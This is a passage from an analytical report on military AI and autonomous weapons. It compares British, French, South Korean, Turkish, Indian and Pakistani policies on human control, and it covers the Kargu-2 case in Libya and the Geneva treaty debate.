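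In the two wars, militaries seem to have used much of the time AI saved to carry out more strikes. RUSI's analysis concludes that AI could refine targeting but that Israel used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can accelerate decisions without sacrificing rigour, but the exercise it cites measured output and staff numbers, which don't show whether a targeting cell made more mistakes than an earlier one. No published study appears to compare civilian deaths with and without the software in either war, so the claim that it has already reduced harm is based on what it could do.

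Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. One obvious feature would compare each site's record with the latest images and block approval until someone explains any difference. At Minab, such a tool might have detected the playground. The reported alerts suggest that a warning alone isn't enough if an officer in a hurry can dismiss it.

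Rules for autonomous weapons would not require such a feature, because the AI in Iran worked on steps before and after weapons were fired, as Just Security notes. Lewis thinks checking the results of strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine decides, because an army that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and he warned that AI that copies existing procedures can repeat that error faster.

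## Britain and France: written requirements for human involvement

Britain and France both promise human control over weapons, and both want more autonomy in them. Their written rules are examples of deliberate human control, a policy that sets requirements for human control in advance. These requirements cover a system's design and use, not just approval at the moment of attack. The British rules also cover targeting software like that used in Gaza and Iran. France's ethics committee left such software out when it set limits on lethal weapons in 2021.

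### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand, so a weapon can meet the requirement while nobody is watching it. The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, whose defences may have to fire faster than the crew could react.

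The policy also says that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and no intention of developing them. It calls weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. The same munition could therefore be acceptable if its crew confined it to one valley for half an hour but unacceptable if they released it with no limits. The promise restricts how Britain designs and uses autonomous weapons but doesn't rule out everything the Pentagon would call autonomous.

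### The Lords ask for a definition

In January 2023 the House of Lords, the upper house of Parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. In its findings of 1 December 2023, summarised in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee expressed surprise that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. An earlier British definition had covered only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which Article 36's *Lords AI committee* dismissed as science fiction.

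The committee proposed a definition of "fully" autonomous weapons that was nearly the same as the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, except that it covered only weapons that use lethal force. It proposed defining "partially" autonomous weapons as those with varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification and engagement.

The government rejected both in February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) argued that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon can do might cover weapons that their users never allow to act on their own. In a debate that April, a minister said that the swift international agreement the committee wanted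 would be "a gift to our adversaries" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

The objection about unused capabilities has some force, since the same drone can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what its owner permits. But a government can define a category of weapon without banning it. The Pentagon has defined autonomous weapons since 2012 and still allows them. The lack of a definition is also convenient because it lets Britain assert that it has no fully autonomous weapons, as another speaker pointed out in the debate, which Parallel Parliament records. The Royal Navy's Phalanx guns, which can fire automatically, would come close to meeting the Lords' definition.

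The committee had also found "context-appropriate" human control hard to define. The UK Ministry of Defence replied that the context includes a weapon's purpose, its surroundings and the likely threats, so a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than a fight in a city. It said human involvement takes place wherever qualified people influence, direct or limit a system. They may do so before an attack through testing and training, during it through targeting and monitoring, and afterwards through reports and investigations. An investigation may prevent later mistakes, but it comes too late to control the attack itself.

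Ministers agreed with the Lords that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that operators need proper training. They also promised to keep human political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, however the armed forces use AI in the systems around them. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the reply merely confirmed the government's existing course. In Geneva, Britain had co-sponsored draft articles in March 2023 to prevent autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with the law of armed conflict.

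### Duties under JSP 936

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned its principles into duties for its staff by issuing *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal directive known as JSP 936. The directive covers weapons, image recognition, command software and tools that propose courses of action. British soldiers tried a planning tool of this last kind in Estonia in 2021. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice.

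Each major organisation in Britain's Ministry of Defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The organisation's executive board must send the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, a yearly statement of ethical assurance with evidence that auditors can check. For every agreed use of a system, staff must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable, and review both if the use changes. The governance chain must also name the people responsible for matters such as the correctness of training data, so operators don't carry all the responsibility.

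As part of the assessment, staff must identify everyone a system could affect, including the targets of military action, and repeat the analysis for each mode and level of autonomy. They must define the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work and test it at and beyond their limits. They must also have measures to constrain its behaviour, for example by area, time or function, and check that the division of work between people and software leaves no gap in accountability.

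**Approval.** A project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start and again after any material change. The rating decides who must approve it:

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
| --- | --- |
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which may delegate the decision |

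The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are working. AI that applies physical force gets "special attention", but it doesn't automatically go to a minister. If a team persuades its superiors that its safeguards are good, those superiors could rate an autonomous munition a moderate risk and approve it within their own organisation. In the United States, the same munition would need senior approval from outside the programme unless an exemption or waiver applied.

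Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the ratings are. The ministry put the assessment method in the directive's second part, which was not publicly available according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a project with the government's defence laboratory. The first part does not list any forbidden systems. Compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does, and the ministry expects that developers could make most concepts acceptable.

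The directive is also less strict than its repeated use of "must" suggests. A cover note calls it an "ideal end state", and teams that can't yet meet it have to understand the risk and plan how to comply. The provision on withdrawing systems leaves less room for interpretation. If a system in use causes severe harm or behaves outside its acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it safely until the right authority has reviewed it.

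Every major organisation had appointed its senior officer by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The appointments show who is supposed to ask the questions, but not whether anyone has refused a weapon. A handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre tells developers what evidence to produce, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by Pulse Augur, examined the practical difficulties of applying the directive, JSP 936, which was due for review by November 2026.

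### France's line between full and partial autonomy

France announced its refusal before it had worked out exactly what it was refusing. In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". The following January the ministry asked its ethics committee for advice. The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of weapon:

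- A **lethal autonomous weapon system** can change its own rules of operation, particularly for attacking targets, beyond the framework people have set. It can act without any assessment of the situation by a human commander. The committee rejects the use, manufacture and export of these weapons.
- A **partially autonomous lethal weapon system** carries out tasks that a commander assigns after assessing the situation, within limits of time and space. The tasks may include identifying and attacking targets. The committee accepts these weapons under conditions.

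France therefore classes many weapons that choose their own targets as only "partially" autonomous. In July 2020, two members of the French parliament had used a much broader definition, which covered any weapon that chooses and attacks a target by itself in a changing environment. The committee's test is closer to "evolution", one of the five characteristics on China's list, although France, unlike China, does not also require the weapon to kill indiscriminately.

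The committee objected to full autonomy partly on constitutional grounds. France's political leaders must be free to direct the armed forces, and a weapon that rewrites its own mission breaks the chain of command. The committee also doubted that such a weapon could comply with the law of armed conflict. It gave the example of a soldier facing an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features, a case that even soldiers don't always resolve the same way. It added that letting a machine decide to fire would undermine soldiers' honour and dignity.

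This refusal cost France little. The French forces saw no operational interest in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, as the Assemblée nationale reported in 2020, and French military definitions described such systems as not yet existing. The armed drones that French troops flew in the Sahel were remotely operated. The conditions for partially autonomous weapons matter more, because they apply to weapons France might want:

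- For each mission, the commander sets the target, the limits of space and time, other constraints and the rules of engagement.
- The weapon must not be able to leave this framework without intervention by the chain of command, which must explicitly approve any new framework even in an emergency.
- Only the chain of command may change the targets or cancel the mission, and it must evaluate the consequences of every lethal action.
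- One weapon may not give another a mission outside the original framework without approval.
- Designers must include ways to keep human control, with emergency deactivation where necessary.
- Engineers must validate the autonomous functions before the weapon enters service and throughout its life, and specify when it may learn during a mission.
- Lawyers must check legality throughout the weapon's life, and officials must record who is responsible for its design, approval and use.
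- Commanders and operators must have training in the weapon's limits.

The committee did not rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept letting a weapon override its specifications for an operational advantage. This is in tension with the rule that a weapon must never be able to leave its framework by itself.

These conditions are also advisory. According to ActuIA, the ministry called the opinion independent, promised to study it, and condemned any wish to develop, use or export weapons whose rules for lethal force could evolve beyond the original framework. The École de guerre économique's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif* still urges France to define a clear national doctrine of effective human control.

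The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces* (January 2025) extended the committee's advice to military AI in general. The committee gave more weight to circumstances this time, advising that human decisions should depend on whether the surroundings are hostile or permissive, and that commanders should, where appropriate, be able to adjust how much a system automates. Officers who make decisions at lower levels must report them to their superiors. The committee also wants soldiers to learn to recognise when an AI function is failing, and to keep the skills to fight without it.

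### From the French line to the two-tier approach

In 2021, France and Germany proposed a similar division in a joint outline in Geneva. Five other European countries joined them in a 2022 proposal to ban weapons outside human control and regulate the rest. This idea became known as the two-tier approach.

A report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) called for a binding convention and, until governments could agree on one, at least a non-binding code of conduct. Its draft resolution started from the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons, which covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

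If the first tier is defined to cover only weapons that escape their chain of command, the ban removes almost nothing from existing arsenals, and nearly all the practical limits must come from the second tier. This suits France, which can support a prohibition and keep the weapons its forces want. The committee's conditions on time, area and targets would still restrict real weapons if governments wrote them into a treaty. Other governments would have to decide in the Geneva talks which of these conditions to accept.

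### One loitering munition under both frameworks

Suppose a company offers Britain and France a loitering munition that searches 20 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes and attacks any vehicle that matches a stored profile of enemy armour. An operator can cancel the attack by radio. The results below follow from each country's written rules, not from decisions about a real weapon.

| Situation | Britain | France |
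| --- | --- | --- |
| The radio link works | Permitted, after a legal review and approval at the level the risk rating requires | Permitted as partially autonomous, if it meets the conditions |
| Jamming cuts the link, and the search continues within the preset limits | Could be permitted, because preset limits can count as human involvement | Could be permitted, but commanders must still evaluate each strike |
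| The software can extend the search area by itself | No explicit ban, so the answer depends on what staff assessed and approved | Against the conditions, and rejected outright if the software can change its own rules of attack |
| The crew wants to attack supply lorries as well | Staff must re-examine how people control the weapon and who is accountable | The chain of command must approve a new framework |

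In the ordinary case, the British and French requirements lead to nearly the same result. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target can satisfy either framework without seeing the vehicle the munition hits. After jamming, the French condition is more demanding because someone has to find out what happened, which may take a second drone if the munition can't report back.

Britain and France differ most clearly over a weapon that can extend its own search area. France judges the weapon by what it is able to do, so good intentions don't help if the software could take it outside the set area. Britain considers whether design, training and limits together give people enough control, and a British team might argue that a two-kilometre extension was just another preset limit. But a French commander could get much the same effect by setting a larger area at the start.

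Neither framework sets a maximum area or time. The earlier worked example assumed 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre and a 4% chance of mistaking one for a military vehicle. At those rates, a munition making a single pass over 20 square kilometres would encounter ten civilian vehicles and misidentify 0.4 of them on average. By the end of a 40-minute search, the commander would have last seen the area at least 40 minutes earlier.

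The French guidelines require risk analysis but don't give an acceptable error rate. Under JSP 936's guidance, when AI replaces human decisions, the risk of failure should be no greater than before. The munition would fail that test if trained crews made the same mistake with 2% of civilian vehicles, but would pass if they made it with 6%, even though it could still hit a school bus. The ICRC would exclude both launches because there are civilians in the area.

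### Allies with looser rules

Britain deals with allies mainly by having its own officials check the AI it receives or shares. JSP 936 acknowledges that partners may develop AI, or use British AI, in ways that conflict with British policy. Before British forces use a foreign system, the Responsible AI Senior Officer "must" be satisfied that it meets that policy, and there must be a statement of ethical assurance. The rule is weaker when Britain shares or exports its own AI, because the officer only "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the recipient will use it properly.

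The directive treats AI outputs as something allies may share, so the duty to check arguably covers a target proposed by an ally's software. An officer may have only ninety seconds to approve a strike, which is too short for that check, so officials would have to assess the ally's tool before the operation. For Australian units in the same position, The Cove suggests labelling recommendations from a partner's system and having a second officer approve the riskier strikes. Britain also supports NATO work on a common certification standard for responsible AI, which could reduce the number of separate national checks.

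France puts more emphasis on owning the technology. The Defence Ethics Committee wanted national sovereignty over the hardware and software behind critical functions, and in 2025 it accepted that control over data would cost money. In both opinions it also wanted French forces to remain able to operate with their allies, though it warned in 2021 that some of them might be less cautious about autonomy. But none of its guidelines covers what a French officer should do with a target proposed by an ally's software.

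### Rearmament since 2025

Britain's ambitions have changed more than its written standard. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review committed the country to world-leading innovation in autonomous systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The ministry concluded that its 2022 case for military AI "has only strengthened" and presented good governance as part of the same programme. It kept JSP 936 as its main policy framework and added officers and guidance to apply it.

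Britain's spending on military AI is harder to trace than its doctrine. When the Lords asked for yearly figures on AI in defence, the ministry said it could hardly give an authoritative total because most of the cost is part of larger programmes. A bigger defence budget therefore doesn't show how much more Britain is spending on weapons that select targets.

In France, the more flexible advice of January 2025 came before most of that year's rearmament decisions, so those decisions can't explain the change. The fear of falling behind dates back to at least 2021, when the committee recommended research into autonomy so that France could counter enemy weapons and keep its technological position. In June 2025, FMES (2025), a French strategic studies institute, was still asking how to set limits that fit democratic values without naively letting competitors get ahead.

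Neither government appears to have withdrawn its promise of human control, but a standard that depends on context can loosen without any change to the text. If British ministers judge the threat to be more serious, they could approve a munition they would have refused in 2022 and justify both decisions with the same phrase. The French rule against leaving the mission framework is harder to loosen this way, although commanders still decide the framework's scope.

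## South Korea, Turkey and India: regional powers that build and export

South Korea, Turkey and India have each had to decide how much of an attack to leave to a machine, though none is trying to outbuild the United States or China. In 2019 all three agreed in Geneva that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They have since interpreted that principle very differently. India also resists a treaty on autonomous weapons that its neighbour Pakistan wants.

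### South Korea's sentry guns

The demilitarized zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about 250 kilometres long. South Korean companies developed two armed sentry robots with this border in mind: Samsung's SGR-A1, completed in 2006, and DODAAM's Super aEgis II, completed in 2010. Both are gun turrets with daylight and thermal cameras. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) explains that such turrets recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

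Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, thought it could, under human supervision. The leader of Samsung's design team had said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, and Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make that decision itself. A university study for the US Navy's research office and several news reports also described an autonomous function. Samsung denied it, saying that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. SIPRI describes a robot that only alerts an operator, who warns the intruder over a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. Each robot reportedly needed an operator and a commander.

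The word "should" is weak evidence. Velez-Green also argued that bad publicity would have stopped Samsung and the government from admitting to an autonomous function even if it existed. That may be true, but it means that no denial could count against the claim that the function existed. Soldiers probably used the gun with human approval, but it is still uncertain what its software could have done without them.

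An operator has time to approve a shot when one person approaches on foot. According to Velez-Green, the SGR-A1 could detect someone about 3.2 kilometres away by day or 1.6 kilometres away at night, and shoot up to 800 metres. A person running at 10 kilometres an hour would need about 14 minutes by day, or five at night, to get from the edge of detection into firing range. Hills and trees shorten that, but the operator still has far more time than a sailor with seconds to stop a missile.

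Velez-Green therefore based the case for autonomy on harder situations, such as snipers, or waves of attackers at several points while one operator watches several guns. By this argument, a defence that could handle them would make a North Korean attack less likely to succeed and so less likely to happen. Velez-Green thought the danger to bystanders was small because there are no civilians in the zone, and noted that Samsung's engineers had programmed the robot to treat anyone there as an enemy. An operator could switch off a gun that made a mistake, but probably only after it had shot someone.

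It is not always safe to assume that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the fences, walked up to a South Korean barracks and knocked on the door to defect. The law protects a soldier who is surrendering. A gun programmed to treat every person as an enemy could avoid shooting him only if it could detect his gesture of surrender in the dark, from hundreds of metres away.

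The Super aEgis II has a human in the loop because customers asked for one. DODAAM designed it to carry out every step by itself, including questioning intruders aloud. According to SIPRI, prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so the company introduced three modes:

- An operator enters a password to unlock the gun and then fires it manually.
- The gun acts by itself while an operator supervises and can override it.
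- The gun acts by itself with nobody supervising.

DODAAM said that all its users had chosen the first mode. SIPRI took this claim from a 2015 BBC report, and it rests on the manufacturer's word. The safeguard is also only a setting, which Qatar and the United Arab Emirates could presumably change. Both countries reportedly use the turrets to guard air bases and infrastructure.

Neither gun became a standard border weapon. According to SIPRI, South Korea never fielded them inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there, and the SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported a trial at a guard post on the zone's "southern side". Both accounts can be true if that post stood just outside the DMZ.

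### Fewer soldiers on the fence

South Korea now has a stronger reason to automate its border than it had in 2006, because its pool of conscripts is shrinking. According to defence ministry figures reported in 송 (2026), the number of 20-year-old men available for service fell from 332,000 in 2019 to 257,000 in 2022, and the ministry expects about 120,000 in 2043. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said that keeping hundreds of thousands of troops in lines along the fence has become "physically impossible", as quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026).

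The ministry wants to reduce the troops at front-line guard posts from 22,000 to about 6,000 by 2040. Spread evenly along the border, that would mean 24 soldiers per kilometre instead of 88, before allowing for shifts and leave. AI would look for anything unusual, and mobile troops would respond. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) reports that software already analyses surveillance video for the 22nd Infantry Division, whose barracks the defector walked up to in 2012.

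This plan replaces soldiers who watch the border but leaves the decision to shoot to a human. It could still weaken human control over that decision, because each remaining soldier will have to deal with nearly four times as many alarms if the total stays the same. Better software might reduce false alarms enough to make up for this, and Choi thinks that accurate monitoring of the border could prevent a retaliatory strike based on a mistake. The ministry also has remedies that don't involve AI. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) lists several, including outsourcing security in rear areas and handing coastal surveillance to the Coast Guard.

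South Korea's plans for attack weapons leave more room for machines to select targets. 송 reports that the ministry intends to acquire more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030 and is developing AI swarms and a long-range attack drone called K-LUCAS. Choi lists a loitering weapon from the manufacturer Hanwha, due in 2029, that would use AI to detect targets while flying. Neither 송 nor Choi explains whether an operator would have to confirm the target.

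The widely repeated figure of 500,000 refers to soldiers who will learn to fly drones, as 송 explains, though Choi writes of "500,000 war drones". The ministry's target for drones was about 60,000 by 2029, revised down from 110,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*.

In an exercise on 14 October 2026, the South Korean army used AI software to assess hostile drones, stopped them with a laser weapon and interceptors, and then sent robots ahead of its troops. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) reports that the army now tests and refines new technology in operational settings instead of waiting until development is complete to introduce it. This may produce better equipment, but it complicates the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I requires of South Korea, because engineers may still be changing a weapon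 in the field.

South Korean diplomats said in Geneva in 2015 that they were wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control. In 2023 South Korea joined Britain and the United States in co-sponsoring draft articles that would not require a person to approve each attack. It also hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI.

South Korea is still developing its domestic rules. Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy* describes a group of about 30 experts drafting safety and reliability standards for AI weapons. Lawmakers planned to pass a Defence AI Framework Act by mid-2026. Choi's account of these plans mostly covers data centres, new offices and funding, and mentions no minimum human role. It reports a fourfold rise, to 142.7 billion won, in spending on AI for command, target identification and related work.

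Choi is more worried about speed than about sentry guns. The Kill Chain, South Korea's plan to destroy North Korean missiles before launch, includes AI partly to shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. If North Korea's leaders believed that the South could find and destroy their nuclear weapons that quickly, they might use them early. This danger could remain even if a South Korean commander personally approved every strike.

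### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021 a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, became the most famous supposed case of a weapon finding and attacking people on its own. Made by the state-owned company STM, it is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2020 the UN-backed government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. A panel of experts described the fighting in a report to the UN Security Council a year later, and Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

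The experts wrote that convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. They said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which they called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

The passage supports much less than several publications concluded from it, which was that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time. The "or" leaves open which weapons hit the convoys, and the second sentence describes the drones' programming, not a particular flight with the link off. The experts named no date, place or victim of a Kargu-2 strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that they did not say for certain that such weapons had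 killed anyone.

The next paragraph of the UN report does mention "significant casualties", but the phrase comes directly after a reference to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and most naturally describes their loss. *The Verge*, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took it to mean casualties among Haftar's troops. Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out in a tweet that the fighting had also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it even harder to attribute casualties to one weapon.

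An attack without a data link might still not have been autonomous, since terminal guidance like that used in Ukraine also works without a link once a pilot has locked on to a target. The word "find" suggests a drone that looks for its own target, but it is the experts' summary, and the passage describes no recovered software or flight record that would show whether the drone or a pilot chose the target.

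STM has given conflicting accounts of how autonomous its Kargu drone is. According to The Independent, the company described a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets and can work in swarms of 20. Its product material gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples of targets. After the UN report attracted attention, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told *Nikkei Asia* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both accounts suited the company, because the first helped to sell the drone and the second answered its critics. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that wants new rules, partly supports Güleryüz in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, which notes that a soldier normally controls the Kargu remotely.

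No later public evidence appears to have settled the matter. The experts were well placed to know that Kargu-2s had reached Libya, and some may plausibly have attacked without a link. Nobody has shown that one selected and killed a person. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told *The Verge* that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software is choosing the target. Wreckage with readable code, like that from Zaporizhzhia in 2026, would have been much better evidence.

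### Turkey's policy and its customers

Turkey seems to have published no military doctrine on autonomous weapons comparable to the Pentagon's directive. In Geneva its diplomats have supported human control and accountability but objected to a general ban while governments disagree about definitions. Turkey abstained when the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it has no duty under that treaty to review new weapons.

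Turkey has exported remotely controlled drones much more widely than autonomous ones. Its best-known drone, Baykar's Bayraktar TB2, has gone to more than 30 countries, and a ground crew flies it and chooses its targets. STM has also sold its Kargu drone abroad. KPBS (2021) says the Kargu can operate both autonomously and manually, so the buyer's orders to its operators determine how much a person decides.

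Libya shows that a supplier's policy may matter little by then. The country was under a UN arms embargo when the drones arrived, and the published passage does not identify who programmed them. Turkish advisers or Libyan soldiers could have done it. Even if Turkey had strict rules for its own operators, those rules might not have applied to the people who launched these drones.

### India's objections to a treaty

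India's ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the Group of Governmental Experts at the Geneva talks in 2017 and 2018. Indian diplomats argue that a binding treaty is premature while governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and that the law of armed conflict already applies. They also warn against stigmatising a technology or widening the gap between countries that have it and countries that don't. The last concern has a precedent in India's own history, since supplier countries restricted its access to nuclear and related technology for decades after it tested a nuclear device in 1974.

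India wants any rules to come from the CCW, where it says governments can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. It voted against the 2023 resolution, which it feared would start a parallel process. India has a point, since a treaty that the main producers refuse to join would restrain few autonomous weapons. But the CCW's consensus rule also gives India a veto. The debate over definitions can also continue without agreement, because some governments, including Britain's, don't want an official definition.

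At home, India has concentrated on whether AI works properly. On 17 October 2024 the chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of the state defence research organisation launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, as The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) reported. Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024) calls it a risk-based assessment framework and lists five principles:

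- reliability and robustness;
- safety and security;
- transparency;
- fairness;
- privacy.

Human control is not one of the five headings. The detailed criteria may deal with it, for example under safety, but a munition could be reliable, secure and well documented and still choose its own targets. Evaluators who applied only the headings would learn whether it attacks what its designers intended, but not who should decide on the attack. India also has a Defence AI Council for strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency to help carry it out. Yet in July 2026 Gowri (2026) was still proposing steps towards "comprehensive regulatory mechanisms" for military AI.

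### After the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used drones in large numbers. India used Israeli-designed loitering munitions, including the Harop, which succeeded the Harpy and can home in on radar signals or follow an operator's commands. Indian officers said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, and that the first wreckage they examined suggested a Turkish model, the Songar.

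The fighting changed India's forces more visibly than its diplomacy. In July 2025 the army chief, General Upendra Dwivedi, announced drone platoons for infantry battalions and new artillery units with loitering munitions. India's trustworthiness framework predates the fighting by seven months, and India does not appear to have published a rule since the fighting began on when a loitering munition may select its own target. There is no public sign that the fighting made India more willing to accept a treaty.

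Pakistan holds the opposite position. In May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, it became the first country to call for a ban on weapons without human control. Its diplomats argue that these weapons are unethical and can't comply with the law of armed conflict. They also say that a government will go to war more readily if its own soldiers aren't at risk, and that the weapons could spread to armed groups. In 2023 Pakistan proposed a binding instrument in Geneva.

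Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another for the first time. Whether he was right depends on how Indian crews used the Harop, and neither government has publicly documented this.

Pakistan and Velez-Green make opposite predictions about whether autonomous weapons encourage war, and both could be right, depending on the weapon. A fixed gun with a range of 800 metres can't be used to invade anybody, but a loitering munition can cross a border without risking a pilot, which makes a limited attack easier to start. Even a small attack is dangerous between nuclear-armed neighbours. Pakistan also has a self-interested reason to make its argument, since India has a much larger economy and could buy more of these weapons.

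### What each country means by control

| | What human control means in its policy or practice | Law it wants | What it sells or fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea | A person approves shots at people; software watches and advises | A ban on weapons that by nature can't comply with existing law | Sentry guns with three modes; AI surveillance; loitering weapons in development |
| Turkey | Diplomats support human control; STM says an operator must authorise an attack | No general ban while definitions are disputed | Remotely piloted TB2s; the Kargu |
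| India | People remain responsible, and the system is reliable | No binding treaty for now, and no talks outside the CCW | Israeli-designed loitering munitions; new drone units |
| Pakistan | A person keeps meaningful control over the weapon | A binding treaty | Armed drones from Turkey and China |

Pakistan's purchases of armed drones don't necessarily contradict its diplomacy, because crews fly most of them remotely and choose what to attack. India's position would let it field the Harop in either mode. South Korea's practice looks the most cautious of the four, but its best-known safeguard exists because foreign customers didn't trust DODAAM's gun, and the company still offers them the other two modes.

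## The campaign for a treaty and the Geneva talks

In 2013, Pakistan was the only country to call for a ban on weapons without human control. By September 2026, 130 states had expressed general support for binding law, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' statements for the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand have led much of the push for a treaty. They have not yet secured one, or even a clear mandate to negotiate one, because the CCW decides by consensus and several military powers object.

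### Why some states want binding law

Both sides set out their arguments in September 2026, at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. The United Nations published a machine transcript of the debate, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Mexico's delegate wanted an instrument that puts protecting victims first, and regretted that the latest draft did not do more to ensure the weapons behave predictably. An unpredictable weapon puts civilians at risk even if nobody intends to break the law.

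Austria argued that governments need legal clarity because many different national interpretations could undermine existing law. Governments do interpret that law differently. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, and Britain and France could reach different answers about a munition that extends its own search area. New Zealand's delegate said a binding instrument would set common obligations and provide a durable framework. Such an instrument would be harder to undo than the American directive, which a president can order rewritten in 90 days.

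Mexico and Brazil also wanted stronger wording on traceability, which means being able to reconstruct what a weapon did and who decided to use it. Without that ability, a rule that people remain accountable is hard to enforce. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the code in the wreckage of the Russian drone but couldn't establish from it what the operators had set the drone to attack.

Under the argument from dignity, a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it rarely makes mistakes. In 2021 Phil Twyford, then New Zealand's disarmament minister, called the prospect of delegating the decision to take a human life to machines "abhorrent". At a 2024 conference in Vienna, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, urged governments to keep decisions about who lives and who dies in human hands. Critics can answer that landmines and artillery shells also violate their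 victims' dignity. Supporters object specifically to a machine choosing a person by matching sensor data to a profile. That is a reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it gives little reason to ban a ship's gun that shoots at missiles.

States without these weapons have their own security reasons for wanting a treaty. In its first resolution on the subject, which Austria led in 2023, the General Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 to an opponent with many more drones, asked the Geneva group to address the transfer and diversion of autonomous systems. The Philippine delegate said the issue should not be left mainly to the great military powers. Such countries would give up less under a treaty than the main producers would, since they mostly don't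 have the weapons, and they are more likely to be attacked with them.

### The case against a treaty

Russia's delegate repeated at the September meeting that existing law is enough, and saw no convincing arguments for further bans or restrictions. One argument for this view is that general rules adapt to new technology better than a list of banned machines.

The American statement at the same meeting weakens this argument, because it listed "how existing IHL rules apply" among the subjects on which the Geneva experts needed more time. If experts who have discussed the question for a decade still can't agree, an officer in the field is unlikely to find the law clear. American officials could reply that the disagreement calls for guidance and exchanges of national practice, and that binding rules would only lock in an unsettled interpretation.

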